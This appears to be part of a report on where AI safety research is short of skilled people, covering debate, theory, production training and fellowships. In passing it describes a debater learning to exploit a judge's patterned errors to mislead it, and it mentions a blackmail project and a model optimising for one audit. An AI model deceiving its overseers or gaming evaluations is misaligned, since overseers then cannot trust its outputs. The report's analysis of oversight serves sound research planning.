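Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. One of the main approaches, debate, trains an AI to win debates before a weaker judge. Researchers hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending it, so that the AI learns to be honest.

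Theory is needed to work out when that hope is justified. If one step in a 1,024-step argument is wrong, a judge with time to check a single step has about a one in a thousand chance of finding the error. But if the honest debater can always say which half of the remaining argument contains it, the judge can find it after ten rounds of halving. The method fails if the honest debater doesn't know where the error is, a flaw Barnes encountered in her experiments with people. More training might produce better debaters, but it wouldn't change which arguments the rules can handle, so someone has to design better rules and work out what they guarantee.

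Good debate rules can still fail in training. Africa calls debate a hard reinforcement learning problem because it runs over many turns, later turns depend on earlier ones, and the reward is sparse and flawed. A debater may get one verdict for the whole exchange, with no indication of which argument decided it.

The judge's accuracy matters a lot here. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and the judge is right 90% of the time, the average advantage of honesty exceeds twice its standard error after about three debates. If the judge is right only 60% of the time, that takes about 100 debates. These figures assume the judge's mistakes are random. If the mistakes follow a pattern, a debater can learn to provoke them, and further training will make it better at misleading the judge.

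A jury is an obvious remedy, but it helps less than one would expect if the jurors tend to make the same mistakes. When the correlation between any two jurors' errors is ρ, averaging the scores of n jurors reduces random error only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent jurors would. Nine jurors with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8. This was one of the unexpected problems in Google DeepMind's debate work, along with a need for benchmarks and datasets that the team could use to measure improvement.

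When the honest debater keeps losing in a debate experiment, the cause could be a bug, a weak judge, too little training or a flaw in the rules. Telling these apart takes both theory and engineering, as does explaining an odd estimate of the local learning coefficient. Of the five agendas, debate best supports the view that researchers fluent in both are the bottleneck.

The evidence about hiring is much weaker. Africa mentions "internal difficulty in getting headcount filled with theory research", apparently at Google DeepMind. This could mean that the team couldn't find suitable theorists, or that it couldn't persuade the company to give them positions. Africa also had the impression that Anthropic's oversight team was training models on conceptually fuzzy tasks rather than developing the theory of oversight. Both remarks are second-hand, but if they are accurate, theory is probably scarcer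 than engineering at the labs.

### Mathematical theory, where few employers exist

Theorists try to state alignment problems precisely enough to prove something about them. One of Africa's examples is defining what it means for one model to "align" its successor, in enough detail to write the procedure as pseudocode.

A proof's usefulness depends on how well its assumptions match reality. According to Africa, Shah expects AI to automate theoretical computer science more slowly than machine learning because it is hard to check the step where a theorist abstracts away from the real situation. A computer can check a theorem about two debaters who always play perfectly, but that doesn't show whether trained debaters are close enough to perfect for the theorem to matter.

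In March 2026, Africa guessed that AI would take over well-scoped mathematical work 6 to 12 months later than comparable machine learning work. That estimate already looks too cautious, given how much AI has since proved. But faster proofs don't settle which definitions to use. Africa expected the returns to funding "the right mathematicians" to rise a lot, and that forecast depends mostly on which mathematicians are funded.

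Theory groups vary in how much engineering they ask for. Resolution treats experimental skill as a bonus for its philosophy job, while Timaeus required its scientists to run experiments. The difference makes sense because someone studying what an agent is may have nothing to measure yet, while someone studying the local learning coefficient has to estimate it in real networks.

Hiring statements are weak evidence about whether theorists are scarce, because there are so few theory jobs. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates that more than 80% of full-time AI safety researchers do empirical work, which leaves less than 20% for theory. This is one person's guess, but only a very large error would change the conclusion that theory jobs are few.

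Ryan Kidd has said that agent foundations lacks good mentors. For now, theory is probably short of people whom others would trust to choose a definition.

### Changing a model that people already use

Some alignment researchers train the models that companies release. Anthropic's *Alignment* page says the team develops methods, environments and datasets for training Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest. The team also works on the "ideal 'assistant' persona" for Anthropic's models.

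Progress here often depends on making one improvement without spoiling anything else, as Shah explained about Gemini. If a model has to meet 100 separate demands, and a change has a 1% chance of harming each of them independently, the chance that it harms at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An engineer who knows the system well enough to halve the risk for each demand brings this down to about 39%. A cleverer safety idea or a better theory of honesty would do the same only if it also made side effects less likely. This is why production experience matters so much in this agenda.

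Some of the knowledge is specific to one company's code. The Google DeepMind advert describes a project in which Arthur Conmy worked with the Gemini safety team to enforce existing safety policies using the model's internals. They first had to solve difficult infrastructure problems because the code that runs Gemini is highly optimized. Later projects could reuse the result with much less effort. An outsider who had written an excellent paper on probes would still have had to learn that infrastructure on the job.

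AI may replace some of this experience, since Claude Sonnet 5 could improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 within days. But Sonnet 5 was trying to score well on one automated audit, while a product team has to meet many demands that no single audit covers.

MATS heard in late 2025 that labs mostly fill production jobs with their existing engineers, so a shortage may never show up in public job postings. It could instead show up as a year's delay between a safety technique working in a paper and reaching users.

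Some hiring for this work favors conceptual skill over engineering. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character and constitution. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that investigated the beliefs behind its priorities, particularly about the potential impact of powerful AI. Such conceptual work can measurably affect training, as rewriting answers to fit the constitution did in the Anthropic blackmail project. A company may need only a few people to write a constitution, compared with dozens to train a model on it, but good engineering can't make up for a constitution that describes the wrong character.

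### Where new researchers train

Fellowship projects show what new researchers are learning. In December 2026, Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp for *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, and labelled each with its research themes. Garg had been applying for short-term AI safety jobs, mostly without success, and came to see each project as a bet by senior people on what the next researchers should work on.

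The decision to back a project also depends on who has time to mentor. An organization with 35 overworked staff can't supervise many fellows, even if it badly needs successors to its staff. Auditing could therefore be short of people and still offer far fewer projects than a well-staffed agenda.

Projects are also hard to count by theme. SPAR's *Research Projects* list for spring 2026 has 137 entries. One, from Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun at Berkeley, uses a model's internal activity to detect and stop harmful plans. It is tagged alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability, so it would count three times in a tally of tags. Another is about screening orders for synthetic DNA, which isn't alignment research. A project count also doesn't show how many people work on each project.

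Most fellowship teams do empirical research, according to the *Roadmap*. MATS's *Summer 2025* page lists theory as one of seven tracks, alongside empirical research, strategy, policy, systems security, biosecurity and founding organizations. After its winter 2023–24 program, MATS planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and to screen more applicants for software engineering.

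The reported shortages are mostly in auditing, production work and theory mentors. Fellowships can't offer practice on a lab's production systems, but they could do more for auditing. Fellows can test public models, and the systems security track is close to what METR's forensics job requires. However, only an audit provides experience with a company's confidential evidence.

The mismatch is also smaller than it seems from the labels. Parikh wanted more people to study how models reason internally, and Lindsey's team now investigates why models misbehave. Someone who spent a fellowship on interpretability has relevant skills for both, and may mainly need practice investigating real incidents rather than tidy research questions.

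*AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* complains more broadly that almost all entry programs train researchers, although research is widely considered not to be the most neglected career in AI safety. That may be true of the field overall, and it agrees with what Kairos and Constellation found about generalists. It fits auditing less well, since METR says it is short of researchers.

| Agenda | Limiting step | Scarce skill | Strength of evidence |
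|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Showing that a method based on a model's internals solves a real safety problem better than a simpler one | Machine learning engineering combined with hands-on interpretability and good judgement | Moderate. Two leading teams changed direction, but the only detailed job advert is from about early 2025 |
| Evaluation and auditing | Measuring very capable models, investigating incidents and getting access to evidence | Security-minded engineering and judgement about ambiguous evidence | Fairly strong that METR is short of people, moderate on which skill it lacks |
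| Scalable oversight (debate) | Turning rules that work on paper into training that works | Theory combined with reinforcement learning, in one person or a close pair | Good on the technical problem, weak on hiring |
| Mathematical theory | Choosing definitions that capture the real concern | Mathematical research taste and the ability to mentor | Weak, because there are few employers and nobody has measured what another theorist would add |
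| Training of deployed models | Improving one behaviour without damaging others | Senior engineering experience with production systems, plus a few people who can decide what to train for | Fairly strong at large labs, though mostly from their own accounts |
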